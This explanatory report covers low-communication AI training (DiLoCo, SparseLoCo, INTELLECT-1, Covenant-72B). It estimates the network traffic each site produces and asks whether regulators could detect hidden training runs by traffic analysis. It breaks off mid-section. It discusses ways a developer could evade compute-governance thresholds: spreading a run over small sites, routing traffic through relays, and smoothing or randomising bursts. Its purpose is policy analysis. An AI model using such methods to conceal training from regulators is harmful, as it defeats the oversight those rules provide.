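# Internet traffic from low-communication AI training and whether outsiders can detect it

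## What is low-communication training, and why look for its traffic?

Low-communication training is a family of methods for training one AI model at several sites that exchange updates rarely, in compressed form, or both. Ordinary training needs its chips close together, connected by very fast cables. Low-communication methods let groups of chips in different cities or countries work on the same model over much slower links, sometimes ordinary internet connections. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2023. These methods matter to regulators because a developer could use them to spread a large training run over sites too small to attract attention. But those sites would still have to send each other data, often across networks run by other operators, who might notice the traffic.

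### Why training normally happens in one building

Chips store a language model as a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers in small steps. At each step, the chips use the model to predict a batch of text piece by piece, measure the error, and compute a gradient. The gradient contains one number for every weight, giving the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. A rule called an optimizer then uses the gradient to update the weights.

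Training on one chip would take far too long, so developers use data parallelism. Each chip, or group of chips, holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. Each share contains different text, so the gradients differ. The chips average the gradients and apply the same update to every copy, which keeps the copies identical.

The copies need to exchange their gradients at every step to average them. For a model with 10 billion weights, each gradient is 10 billion numbers, or 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing time of one step for such a model at 0.8 seconds, while sending 20 gigabytes over a 100-megabit home connection takes about 27 minutes. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) gives this exchange as the reason large models normally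 train in one datacenter.

Distance also adds delay, whatever the link's bandwidth. Light in optical fiber travels at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and every extra connection along the route adds a little more delay. This is hardly noticeable for one message but matters a lot when an exchange happens several times a second.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives a worked example of how synchronization slows training. Suppose each step takes 4 seconds to compute, and synchronizing the copies of the model over the internet takes 60 seconds. If the copies synchronize after every step, the chips do useful work for 4 seconds out of 64, or 6.25% of the time. If they synchronize only every 500 steps, roughly every 33 minutes, the figure rises to over 97%. The hard part is ending up with a good model, since copies that train separately for 500 steps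 drift apart.

### How DiLoCo works

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, deal with the drift by using two optimizers, one inside each site and one across all of them. A round goes like this, with *k* sites and shared weights θ:

1. Every site starts from the same copy of the weights, θ(t−1), and has its own share of the training text.
2. Each site trains alone for *H* local steps with a standard optimizer (AdamW). Its own chips still exchange gradients at every step, over fast local cables, but nothing needs to leave the site.
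3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with: Δᵢ = θ(t−1) − θᵢ(t). This difference is the pseudo-gradient, which many papers call the outer gradient.
4. The sites average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δₖ) / k.
5. The second optimizer treats Δ as if it were an ordinary gradient and applies it to the old shared weights, which gives θ(t). Every site takes θ(t) as its starting point for the next round.

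If a single weight starts a round at 1.00 and two sites end at 0.90 and 0.80, their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.20, with an average of 0.15. The simplest outer update subtracts that average from the starting weight to get 0.85, which is the mean of the two sites' weights. DiLoCo instead uses Nesterov momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, because Douillard and colleagues found that it worked best. Charles and colleagues point out that the pseudo-gradient Δ is generally not the gradient of any function, so the method rests more on experiment than on theory.

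In the main experiment, eight workers trained copies of a 150-million-parameter model for 128 rounds with *H* = 500. The resulting model had a perplexity of 15.02 (perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Ordinary data parallelism, with the same time and computing power, reached 15.30 while communicating 500 times as often. Raising *H* from 50 to 1,000 worsened perplexity by only 2.9%. When Douillard and colleagues randomly dropped half of all the updates, perplexity worsened by only 2.1%. This suggests that a site can skip some exchanges without ruining the run, which matters to anyone trying to detect the traffic.

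Those models were small, but Charles and colleagues later trained models of up to 10 billion parameters, synchronizing every 30 steps. DiLoCo's final error was slightly lower than data parallelism's with two copies of the model (by 0.19%) and slightly higher with four (by 0.29%). All of these results show that rare synchronization can work, but they measure model quality, not traffic between distant sites.

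### Synchronizing less often and sending less each time

A full pseudo-gradient has one number per weight, like an ordinary gradient. The basic version of DiLoCo therefore saves communication only by making *H* times fewer exchanges, each as large as before.

The other way to send less data is to shrink each update. One option is to round the numbers. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) cut each value from 32 bits to 4, a compression ratio of 8, and saw no loss of quality in models of up to billions of parameters. A second option is to send only a small share of the values. SparseLoCo, the method behind *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026), does this and also synchronizes rarely. Other methods synchronize as often as ordinary training does and rely entirely on making each message much smaller.

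The two savings multiply, so a site that synchronizes every 100 steps and sends 4-bit values transmits 1/800 as much data as one that sends 32-bit gradients at every step.

Nobody knows exactly how far updates can be shrunk. In Reddy's simulations, a tiny model trained to completion needed about 5 bits per value, while a 70-million-parameter language model early in training needed only 1. Reddy concludes that the number of bits needed is somewhere between the two, but notes that nobody has measured what a language model needs late in training. An outsider therefore can't work out an update's size from the model's size alone.

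### Bandwidth, average rate and volume

Papers in this field use "bandwidth" to mean several different things, which causes confusion about what an observer would see. Here, bandwidth means the most data a link can carry per second. Total volume is the amount of data that crosses the link over some period, such as a day. Average rate is that volume divided by the length of the period.

Suppose a site sends 4 gigabytes (a billion 32-bit weights) once every 2,000 seconds. It averages 16 megabits per second, or about 173 gigabytes a day. On a 1-gigabit link, it could send each update in a 32-second burst and then stay silent for about half an hour. If its chips can keep training while the update travels, it could instead use a 20-megabit link and send almost continuously. The daily volume and average rate are the same in both cases, so an observer would need finer measurements, such as per-second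 traffic, to tell them apart.

Plain DiLoCo divides the volume of traffic by *H*, but *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) points out that it doesn't lower the peak, because the whole update still has to cross at once at each synchronization. (Streaming DiLoCo lowers the peak by sending the model in pieces.) The bandwidth a developer wants therefore depends on how much idle time they will accept for the chips. Charles and colleagues simulated this for a 405-billion-parameter model. To keep the chips computing half the time, ordinary data parallelism needed 126.5 gigabits per second and DiLoCo with *H* = 100 needed 2.0. To keep them computing 95% of the time, DiLoCo with the same *H* needed 33.9 gigabits per second, seventeen times the bandwidth for the same volume per round.

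### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

Encryption scrambles the content of a connection so that only the two ends can read it, which prevents anyone in between from opening a packet and finding a pseudo-gradient. Addresses stay readable because the network needs a destination to deliver each packet. Encryption also does little to change how much data passes or when. These addresses, volumes and times are metadata, and network operators keep some of it in summaries called flow records. Drawing conclusions from metadata is called traffic analysis.

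Even the metadata can be misleading, because if a site sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN) or another relay, a nearby observer sees the relay's address instead of the other sites' addresses.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes that traffic monitoring is probably ineffective, but calls for more research before the matter is settled. Most internet traffic is encrypted, so observers can analyze only its volume and routing. In Rahman's simulations, a site in a very large training run needs less than 40 megabits per second, which is below the average American household's upload speed of 57. That leaves room to disguise the traffic with pauses and random variation. Rahman based the conclusion on simulations and reasoning about possible disguises, and did not test an actual detector.

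### Why a regulator would look

Several laws use the amount of computing in a training run, measured in total arithmetic operations (FLOP), to decide which models deserve scrutiny. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's SB 53 sets transparency rules for developers who train above 10²⁶. In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues proposed a stricter international agreement that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Such rules are easiest to enforce when large training runs need large sites, which use too much power and cover too much ground to hide.

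Rahman simulated a developer who keeps every site within the 16-chip limit and connects the sites at 100 megabits per second. These were the cheapest ways to cross each threshold:

| Training compute reached | Sites | Hardware cost | Compute that would give an equally good model at one well-run site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $30.7 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
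| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

As the last column shows, the largest setup crosses California's threshold but produces a model that one efficient site could match with about a fifth of the computing. The estimates are also extrapolations, because Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion parameters. The largest published DiLoCo-style run that Rahman cites, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, which is below even the lowest threshold in the table. The weakness in the rules therefore looks real at the low end, but becomes more speculative and much more expensive to exploit toward the top.

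Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of training that policy debates often conflate. In distributed training, one organization coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 across multiple datacenters. In decentralized training, many contributors supply their own chips, ideally with no central coordinator, though Kryś and colleagues say no project had fully achieved this by 2025. Their example of decentralized training is INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the startup Prime Intellect trained over the internet on chips from many contributors. The developer in Rahman's scenario is doing distributed training, because a single owner controls the many small sites.

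Some researchers think the worry is exaggerated. For single owners, the compute-governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* (2025) that only around a dozen companies own enough datacenter capacity for a frontier model, even counting capacity across all their locations, so a government could watch their chip purchases instead. For volunteers, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* (2025) finds that decentralized training is growing about twentyfold a year and could technically work at the frontier, but that its developers probably won't gather enough chips this decade. Both arguments depend on who has the chips, so governments that track chips well have much less need to study network traffic. Traffic matters most for chips that governments have lost track of, or for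 rules with thresholds far below the frontier.

Traffic monitoring is also missing from at least one prominent list of options. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes five methods that a country could use without the other side's cooperation: remote sensing (such as satellite and infrared images), whistleblowers, energy monitoring, analysis of customs data, and financial intelligence. An appendix mentions signals intelligence, the closest option to traffic monitoring, as one way for intelligence services to find hidden facilities that satellites miss. Wasil and colleagues concede that the five methods work less well when a developer spreads its computing over many smaller sites, and low-communication training makes that easier to do.

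A developer can split a training run across sites small enough that their heat and power use look ordinary, but the sites still have to exchange updates. Kryś and colleagues suggest that regulators might catch such a run by monitoring how much data a group of chips exchanges and with which internet addresses. They expect this to be difficult unless cloud companies share information with one another. They also note that INTELLECT-1 synchronized only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could blur the pattern by making each exchange last longer.

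## How much data does a training site send and receive?

Anyone who knows a run's settings can work out the size of its updates, even when they are encrypted. The size depends on how many weights the model has, what share of them a site sends, and how many bits each sent value takes up:

*update size in bytes = weights × share sent × bits per value ÷ 8*

In the simplest case, a site sends every value in the model. In *OpenDiLoCo* (2024), an early test of DiLoCo across continents, the sites exchanged all 1.1 billion values of a small model at 16 bits each, so one update was 2.2 gigabytes. A site that sends only some of the values must also send an index for each one, which gives its position in the model, and the bits per value must include that index.

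The traffic at each site also depends on how the sites swap their updates. For M sites and an update of size U, one round costs each site:

| Exchange method | Sent | Received |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2(M−1)/M × U | 2(M−1)/M × U |
| Every site uploads once and fetches all the other updates | U | (M−1) × U |
| Central server that averages the updates | U | U |

In a ring, each site cuts its update into M equal pieces, and the sites pass pieces around a circle, each adding its own values to a piece before passing it on. After M−1 passes every piece is a complete sum, and another M−1 passes carry the sums to every site. Each site sends U/M per pass, for a total of 2U(M−1)/M, which stays below 2U however many sites join. If each site instead downloads the updates of all the others, its download grows with each site that joins. The server row assumes that sites send all their values. If each site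 sends a different small selection, the average has a value wherever any site sent one, so the server's reply can be much larger than a site's upload.

The average rate is these volumes divided by the length of a round, which is the time the local steps take plus any time the chips wait for the exchange. A site with twice as many chips that finishes the same local steps in half the time sends about twice as much data per day, so the model's size alone is a poor guide to daily traffic.

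### INTELLECT-1: all the values, at 8 bits

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to apply the formula to a real run. The run lasted 42 days in late 2024 and connected up to 14 sites at a time in a ring.

The sites shrank their updates by quantization, rounding each value to one of a small set of levels. For each block of weights, a site divided the range within six standard deviations of the average into 256 equal buckets. It then sent each value's bucket number, which takes 8 bits instead of 32. The receiving site replaced each bucket number with the average of the values in that bucket and added the results in 32 bits to limit rounding error.

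At 8 bits each, the model's 10 billion values make a 10-gigabyte update. In a ring of 14, each site sends 1.86 times that, or 18.6 gigabytes, and receives the same. The 100 local steps took 38 minutes and the median worldwide synchronization took 469 seconds, so a round lasted about 46 minutes. Each site therefore averaged roughly 580 gigabytes a day in each direction, or 54 megabits per second (Mb/s).

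These byte counts are calculated from the settings, because Jaghouar and colleagues reported how long the exchanges took but not how many bytes they moved. The calculated size is consistent with the measured times. Moving 18.6 gigabytes in 469 seconds takes 317 megabits per second. Among sites within the United States, where the median exchange took 103 seconds, the same calculation gives between 0.8 and 1.6 gigabits per second, depending on how many sites took part. Jaghouar and colleagues put the available bandwidth at 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second, and an exchange around a ring can go only as fast as its slowest link.

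The daily figure is approximate because the run started with only 4 sites, and a ring of 4 would have sent 15 gigabytes per round. Packet headers and resent packets also add to every total in this section.

### Covenant-72B: one value in 64

Covenant-72B is about seven times larger than INTELLECT-1, yet its sites sent much smaller updates. Volunteers trained it over the internet with SparseLoCo, which combines quantization with sparsification (sending only some of the values) (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). Each site divides the pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 values and sends the 64 largest from each block, rounded to 2 bits. Recording a value's position in its block takes another 12 bits, so each value sent takes 14 bits in total.

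In Douillard and colleagues' Streaming DiLoCo experiments, setting values to zero hurt the model much more than rounding them. SparseLoCo leaves out 98% of each update but avoids this harm through error feedback. Each site stores what it has not yet sent. Every round, it multiplies the stored values by 0.95, adds the new pseudo-gradient, sends the largest values and subtracts what it sent. If one weight's pseudo-gradient is 0.10 every round, too small to send on its own, its stored value grows from 0.10 to 0.195 and then 0.285, until it is among the 64 largest in its block and is sent.

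In *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, which introduced SparseLoCo, Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) tested why this works. Adding sparsification to ordinary DiLoCo gave poor results, even with error feedback. It worked once they removed DiLoCo's shared momentum, because the store of unsent values has much the same effect.

The full calculation for Covenant-72B goes like this:

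1. The model has 72.7 billion weights. Sending 64 of every 4,096 leaves 1.14 billion values.
2. At 14 bits each, they make an update of 1.99 gigabytes. The full 32-bit update would be 291 gigabytes, so the compression ratio is 146, which is the figure Lidin and colleagues publish.
3. Each site uploads its update once, to cloud storage, and downloads everyone else's. With 20 contributing sites, that is 1.99 gigabytes up and 19 × 1.99 = 37.8 gigabytes down.
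4. A round has 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so there are 68 rounds in a day. Each site sends about 135 gigabytes and receives about 2.6 terabytes.
5. The average rates are 12.5 Mb/s up and 238 Mb/s down.

The maximum was twenty contributing sites per round, but the average was 16.9, which lowers the download to about 2.1 terabytes a day. Another seven or eight sites per round submitted updates that the run didn't use. An observer couldn't have told these updates from the ones it used by their size.

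A Covenant-72B site sent less than a quarter as much data per day as an INTELLECT-1 site and received more than four times as much. Its 1.99-gigabyte update was slightly smaller than *OpenDiLoCo*'s, although Covenant-72B is 66 times the size of *OpenDiLoCo*'s model.

### A transfer time that doesn't add up

Lidin and colleagues report the 70 seconds of communication with each site limited to 110 Mb/s up and 500 Mb/s down. Those speeds are too slow to transfer the volumes above in that time. The upload alone would take 145 seconds, and the downloads would take 604 seconds, or about ten minutes. In 70 seconds, a site could download only two of the other 19 updates. Even with the average of 16.9 contributors, the downloads would take over eight minutes.

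Neither paper explains the gap. Sarfi and colleagues say the 70 seconds came from test measurements on a 70-billion-parameter model with 20 sites, and that the test machine never exceeded those two speeds. Their smaller test, on an 8-billion-parameter model, has a similar gap. Each exchange took 12 seconds, and Lidin and colleagues put the number of sites at 15. If the test used the same compression, the downloads should have taken 49 seconds.

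One possible explanation is a mix-up between megabits and megabytes. At 500 megabytes per second, the downloads would take about 73 seconds in the large test and 6 in the small one, close to the reported times. This is a guess, though, and both papers consistently use Mb/s. The tests may also have used smaller updates than the final run.

The discrepancy affects the speed an observer would see more than the volume. If the 70-second figure is right, each site downloaded at more than 4 gigabits per second, far faster than an ordinary home connection. If the speed limits are right, each round lasted about 32 minutes, and a site sent about 90 gigabytes a day and received 1.7 terabytes. In that case, the daily volume is a third lower than the estimate above, and the link is almost nine times slower.

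### How much smaller could updates get?

Covenant-72B's updates could probably be smaller. Each index takes up 12 of every 14 bits, but the theoretical minimum for this selection is 7.36 bits per index. Reaching that minimum would shrink the update to 1.3 gigabytes. Lidin and colleagues tried more compact encodings but rejected them because they slowed the system down too much. Sarfi and colleagues built one that came within a few tenths of a bit of the minimum at similar settings, and they describe the added time as negligible.

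There is less room to shrink the values themselves. In Sarfi and colleagues' tests on a 512-million-parameter model, 2 bits per value gave the same final loss as 32 bits (2.70, where lower is better), but 1 bit raised it to 4.79. If the values to send were chosen at random, sites could agree on the positions in advance and wouldn't need to send the index, but random selection raised the loss to 2.98.

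The same paper compares several methods at this model size, with eight sites and 10 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). Multiplying each update's size by the number of synchronizations gives the total for the run, before any multiplier for the exchange method:

| Method | Update size | Synchronizations | Total | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism, 16-bit | 1.02 GB | 2,445 | 2,494 GB | 2.69 |
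| DiLoCo, 8-bit | 512 MB | 163 | 84 GB | 2.76 |
| DeMo, 0.78% of values | 10 MB | 2,445 | 24 GB | 2.83 |
| SparseLoCo, 3.12% of values | 17 MB | 163 | 2.8 GB | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo, 0.78% of values | 5.5 MB | 163 | 0.9 GB | 2.79 |

DeMo, a method from Nous Research, sends a small update after every step instead of saving up changes for a round. The 40-billion-parameter Consilience run uses DeMo. If it used the settings in the table (an 8-bit value and a 12-bit index), each site would send about 0.8 gigabytes per step, but the run may use other settings.

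In its best result, SparseLoCo transferred about a thirtieth as much data as DiLoCo and produced a better model. However, a developer who combines very rare synchronization with very small updates should expect a worse model or a longer run. With 15 local steps, Sarfi and colleagues got the lowest loss by sending 3.12% of the values. With 100 local steps, the best of the settings they tried was 25%, and sending 3.12% raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.96. Synchronizing about seven times less often therefore required sending eight times as many values per update to get the lowest loss, which cancels most or all of the saving.

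### Simulations of larger runs

The evidence for models larger than Covenant-72B comes from simulation. Douillard and colleagues simulated the bandwidth needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time for models of 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. Their summary gives 1 to 5 gigabits per second for Streaming DiLoCo and 100 to 300 for data parallelism. Their detailed results are a little further apart, at 1.1 to 2.0 for Streaming DiLoCo and 222 to 391 for data parallelism. The required bandwidth falls as the model grows because each piece of the update is sent while the chips compute the next step, and in the simulation the steps lengthen (from 0.1 to 4.9 seconds) faster than the pieces grow.

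These simulated sites send far more data than Covenant-72B's. A 100-billion-parameter model at 4 bits has a 50-gigabyte update, and 100 steps of 4.9 seconds take just over eight minutes. With two such sites, each would send nearly 9 terabytes a day. Most of the difference in daily upload comes from Covenant-72B's heavier compression, but the simulated sites also complete more than twice as many rounds, since Covenant-72B's sites needed 20 minutes for 30 steps.

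The formula counts every weight, even though mixture-of-experts models use only some of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 35 billion weights at a time, but the sites have to synchronize all 671 billion. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging 32-bit gradients for a model of this size over a 60 Mb/s home connection would take 8 days per step and about 5,000 years for the full run. In Douillard and colleagues' simulation, Streaming DiLoCo keeps the chips busy almost all the time with 4 Gb/s of bandwidth.

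Decoupled DiLoCo, Google's later version, uses a central server. It divides the model into 24 fragments, and each site sends one fragment and receives one at every step, so the entire model crosses the link once in each direction every 24 steps. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports that the method needs roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth of data parallelism. Exchanging the model every 24 steps instead of every step cuts the volume of data by a factor of 24. Some of the remaining bandwidth reduction presumably comes from giving each fragment two full steps to arrive.

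Rahman's simulator, which keeps each site within the 16-chip limit, is the most relevant to hidden training. In it, the cheapest way to reach 10²⁵ FLOP depends heavily on the speed of each site's connection:

| Connection per site | Sites | Local steps | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Mb/s | 3,082 | 4 | $2.79 billion |
| 30 Mb/s | 168 | 61 | $118.6 million |
| 57 Mb/s up, 310 down (US average) | 34 | 20 | $30.7 million |
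| 100 Mb/s | 34 | 19 | $30.7 million |
| 300 Mb/s | 23 | 7 | $18.6 million |
| 1,000 Mb/s | 16 | 2 | $12.9 million |

Rahman claims that such a run needs less than 40 Mb/s per site, and this table shows what staying under that limit would cost. The cost starts to climb steeply somewhere between 57 and 30 Mb/s, and at 10 Mb/s it is in the billions. A developer with a fast connection saves money by synchronizing every few steps, which creates more traffic. Keeping traffic low therefore costs money, and a developer who didn't expect to be watched would probably send and receive a good deal more data.

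The 40 Mb/s figure also depends heavily on the compression ratio. Rahman assumes a ratio of 150, based almost entirely on Covenant-72B, and assumes that this compression reduces training efficiency by 1%. The 34-site run trains a 160-billion-parameter model, so each update would be 4.3 gigabytes. At the ratio of 16 that the simulator used before Covenant-72B came out, each update would be 40 gigabytes. One successful run at 72.7 billion parameters is decent evidence that the higher ratio would work at 160 billion, but that run involved only 20 sites, so it is weaker evidence for runs with thousands.

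How the sites exchange updates matters just as much. If 34 sites fetched one another's updates the way Covenant-72B's sites did, each would download 33 times what it sent. A site that sent 10 Mb/s on average would receive 330 Mb/s, more than the average American household's download speed. To stay under 40 Mb/s in both directions, the developer would need a ring or a server that averages the updates and compresses the result.

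The formula doesn't cover all the traffic at the very top of Rahman's range. The simulated runs with 2,880 and 4,706 sites split each copy of the model between two sites, because one site can't hold a large enough model. Each pair has to exchange intermediate results during every step, on top of the updates. Rahman calls this kind of run particularly sensitive to assumptions, and extrapolates by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and by a factor of up to 250 in the number of copies. The 40 Mb/s figure is plausible for a few dozen sites, but it is little more than a guess for thousands.

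### Training data, checkpoints and new sites

Sites also need text to train on, but this adds little traffic. A Covenant-72B site processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, which came to 11.8 million tokens per round. Assuming 4 bytes per token, since the model's vocabulary is too large for 2, that is 47 megabytes per round and about 3 gigabytes a day. Sites downloaded the text ahead of time in large pieces, so it didn't have to arrive at any particular moment.

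A new site has to download far more, because it needs a copy of the current model before it can start. In INTELLECT-1, new sites fetched the weights and the optimizer's stored values directly from a site already in the run, which took 30 to 60 minutes. The optimizer stores two extra numbers per weight, so at 32 bits per number the transfer would be 120 gigabytes, as much as a site sent in six or seven ordinary rounds. These transfers happened only every few days. Jaghouar and colleagues paused training during them, since new sites otherwise caused small jumps in the model's error.

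Covenant-72B's weights alone take up 145 gigabytes at 16 bits each, more than a site uploaded in a day. At least 70 participants took part in the run, with at most 20 in any round, so dozens must have joined partway through and downloaded the model.

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved in case a run crashes, create outside traffic only if a site stores them elsewhere. INTELLECT-1's sites saved theirs to disk. For a model of that size, each copy backed up to another location would add 120 gigabytes of uploads, and several backups a day could easily double a site's total.

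INTELLECT-1's sites also sent a short "still running" signal every two seconds and continually tested the speed of the links between them. The signals add almost nothing to the volume, but they continue while the chips are computing and the sites aren't exchanging updates.

### Which figures come from real runs?

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, median time per exchange | 103 s within the US, 469 s worldwide | Measured (Jaghouar and colleagues) |
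| INTELLECT-1, traffic per site with 14 sites | 18.6 GB each way per round; 580 GB a day; 54 Mb/s | Calculated |
| INTELLECT-1, time for a new site to fetch the model | 30–60 minutes | Measured (Jaghouar and colleagues) |
| INTELLECT-1, size of that transfer | 120 GB | Calculated, assuming 32-bit values |
| Covenant-72B, communication time per round | 70 s | Measured, but conflicts with the stated speeds (Lidin and colleagues) |
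| Covenant-72B, upload per site | 1.99 GB per round; 135 GB a day; 12.5 Mb/s | Calculated |
| Covenant-72B, download per site with 20 sites | 37.8 GB per round; 2.6 TB a day; 238 Mb/s | Calculated |
| Covenant-72B, transfer times at the stated speeds | 145 s up, 604 s down | Calculated |
| Covenant-72B, training text per site | 3 GB a day | Calculated, assuming 4 bytes per token |
| SparseLoCo, 512-million-parameter model, total updates per site | 0.9–2.8 GB for the entire run | Calculated from sizes in Sarfi and colleagues |
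| Streaming DiLoCo, bandwidth for 1–100 billion parameters | 1–5 Gb/s, against 100–300 for data parallelism | Simulated (Douillard and colleagues) |
| Hidden run above 10²⁵ FLOP, traffic per site | Under 40 Mb/s | Simulated (Rahman) |

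## Does the traffic come in regular bursts?

In plain DiLoCo, traffic comes in regular bursts because no site can start a new round until it has the average of every site's update. A site that finishes early has to wait for the slowest one. The links therefore stay quiet while the chips compute, and then all the sites transfer at once.

Two numbers describe this rhythm. The period is the time from the start of one burst to the start of the next, and the duty cycle is the share of that time the sites spend exchanging updates. Both follow from durations that the developers timed:

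| Run | Local steps | Exchange | Period | Duty cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 20 min | 70 s (average) | 21.2 min | 5.5% |
| SparseLoCo test, 8 billion parameters | 4.5 min | 12 s (average) | 4.7 min | 4.3% |
| INTELLECT-1, US sites only | 38 min | 103 s (median) | 39.7 min | 4.3% |
| INTELLECT-1, US and Europe | 38 min | 382 s (median) | 44.4 min | 14.4% |
| INTELLECT-1, worldwide | 38 min | 469 s (median) | 45.8 min | 17.1% |

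Lidin and colleagues report that INTELLECT-1's worldwide exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, which would make its duty cycle 18%. If Covenant-72B's stated link speeds are right and its reported 70 seconds is wrong, its duty cycle was about 38%. If the 70 seconds is right, the burst probably lasted a little less than 70 seconds, because that figure also includes the time spent compressing the update and applying the result.

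Covenant-72B's bursts should be unusually regular, because Lidin and colleagues fixed the computing window at 20 minutes. INTELLECT-1's computing time also hardly varied, but the length of its exchanges did. Jaghouar and colleagues found that exchange times within the US varied little, while some worldwide exchanges took twice the median. One round could therefore last 46 minutes and another 54. If a site failed during an exchange, the others tried again without it. Each pause to let a new site copy the model also delayed every later burst by 30 to 60 minutes.

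The quiet periods still contain some traffic, such as Covenant-72B's downloads of training text and INTELLECT-1's bandwidth tests.

### How an observer would find the period

Suppose an observer has a list of byte counts for one site, one count per minute. The standard way to look for a rhythm is autocorrelation, which compares the list with a copy of itself shifted by *k* minutes:

*r(k) = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(xₜ₊ₖ − x̄) / Σ (xₜ − x̄)²*

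Here *xₜ* is the count in minute *t* and *x̄* is the average count. The value of *r* is close to 1 if busy minutes line up with busy minutes after the shift, and close to 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

Suppose a site with Covenant-72B's timing sends at a constant speed for 70 seconds every 21 minutes and 10 seconds, on a link with no other traffic. One day gives 1,440 one-minute counts and 68 rounds. With a shift of 10 minutes, every burst lines up with a silent period and *r* is −0.08. With a shift of 21 minutes, nearly every burst lines up with the next one and *r* is 0.97. *r* peaks again at multiples of the period.

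Real rounds vary in length, and network operators often count over longer intervals than a minute. Calculating the same example with both complications gives:

| Length of each round | Counting interval | *r* after one round | *r* after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 minute | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Varies by 1 minute (standard deviation) | 1 minute | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| Always the same | 5 minutes | 0.77 | 0.63 |
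| Varies by 1 minute (standard deviation) | 5 minutes | 0.72 | 0.35 |

The variation does more damage over ten rounds because it accumulates. Each round starts when the previous one ends, so a late burst delays all the later ones. After ten rounds the typical drift is √10, or about three minutes, which is longer than the burst itself. (If the sites followed a fixed timetable instead, a late burst wouldn't affect the next one, and the later peaks wouldn't fade like this.)

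Five-minute counts can't be shifted by exactly 21 minutes, and the nearest shift, 20 minutes, lines the bursts up imperfectly. The best match comes at 85 minutes, almost exactly the length of four rounds, where *r* is back up to 0.97 if the rounds are perfectly regular. An observer could mistake 85 minutes for the period. Coarse counts also hide how long a burst lasted, but they hide small variations in timing too, so a minute's variation lowers *r* much less than it does with one-minute counts.

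A frequency spectrum shows the same rhythm by breaking the counts into waves and measuring how strong each one is. The example would have a peak at 68 cycles per day and more at multiples of that (136, 204 and so on), because short bursts don't look like a single smooth wave. One-minute counts can show frequencies up to 720 cycles per day, enough for ten of these peaks, while five-minute counts stop at 144, enough for two. Variation in the length of rounds spreads out all the peaks.

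Other traffic on the link lowers the peaks too. If training accounts for only a tenth of the variation in the counts, and the rest is random, the 0.97 falls to about 0.10. With random counts alone, *r* would stay within about 0.05 of zero at most shifts over a day, so 0.10 still stands out at a shift the observer chose in advance. A peak of 0.10 is less convincing if the observer tried hundreds of shifts, since about one in twenty will pass 0.05 by chance. Ordinary traffic isn't random either, since scheduled jobs also repeat at regular intervals.

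### Sending the model in pieces

Long quiet periods between bursts of traffic are easy to spot. But the chips sit idle during each burst, so several newer methods spread the traffic out, which also makes the pattern less pronounced.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronizes them in turn. Each fragment still waits *H* steps between synchronizations. In an example from Douillard and colleagues with *H* = 100 and two fragments, the sites exchange the first fragment at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the second at steps 150, 250 and so on. If the fragments are equal in size, the bursts are half as large and come twice as often as when the sites synchronize the whole model at once.

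Larger models have more fragments. Douillard and colleagues chose three layers per fragment, so their 100-billion-parameter model, which has 108 layers, would have 36 fragments. At the 4.9 seconds per step in their simulation, a fragment would be sent about every 14 seconds, so the number of bytes sent each minute would be almost constant.

Streaming DiLoCo also overlaps sending with computing. A site sends a fragment, trains for a few more steps while the fragment travels, and then merges the average into its current weights. Douillard and colleagues found that the loss rose by less than 0.2% with overlaps of up to 10 steps, and they recommend no more than 5. In the 100-billion-parameter example, 5 steps last about 25 seconds, longer than the 14 seconds between fragments. On a link that took the full 25 seconds to send a fragment, each transfer would still be running when the next one began,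 so the traffic would have no gaps. A link fast enough to finish each fragment before the next one began would leave gaps again. Overlap therefore lets a developer smooth the traffic, but only if the link is slow enough or the developer deliberately limits its speed.

Sites can also use different overlaps. When Douillard and colleagues let one of two sites receive its updates up to 5 steps after sending, while the other waited only 1, the model was barely worse. In a footnote they mention, only as a possibility, an extreme version of streaming that sends a constant stream of randomly chosen parameters and so would have no period.

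### Spreading one exchange over a whole round

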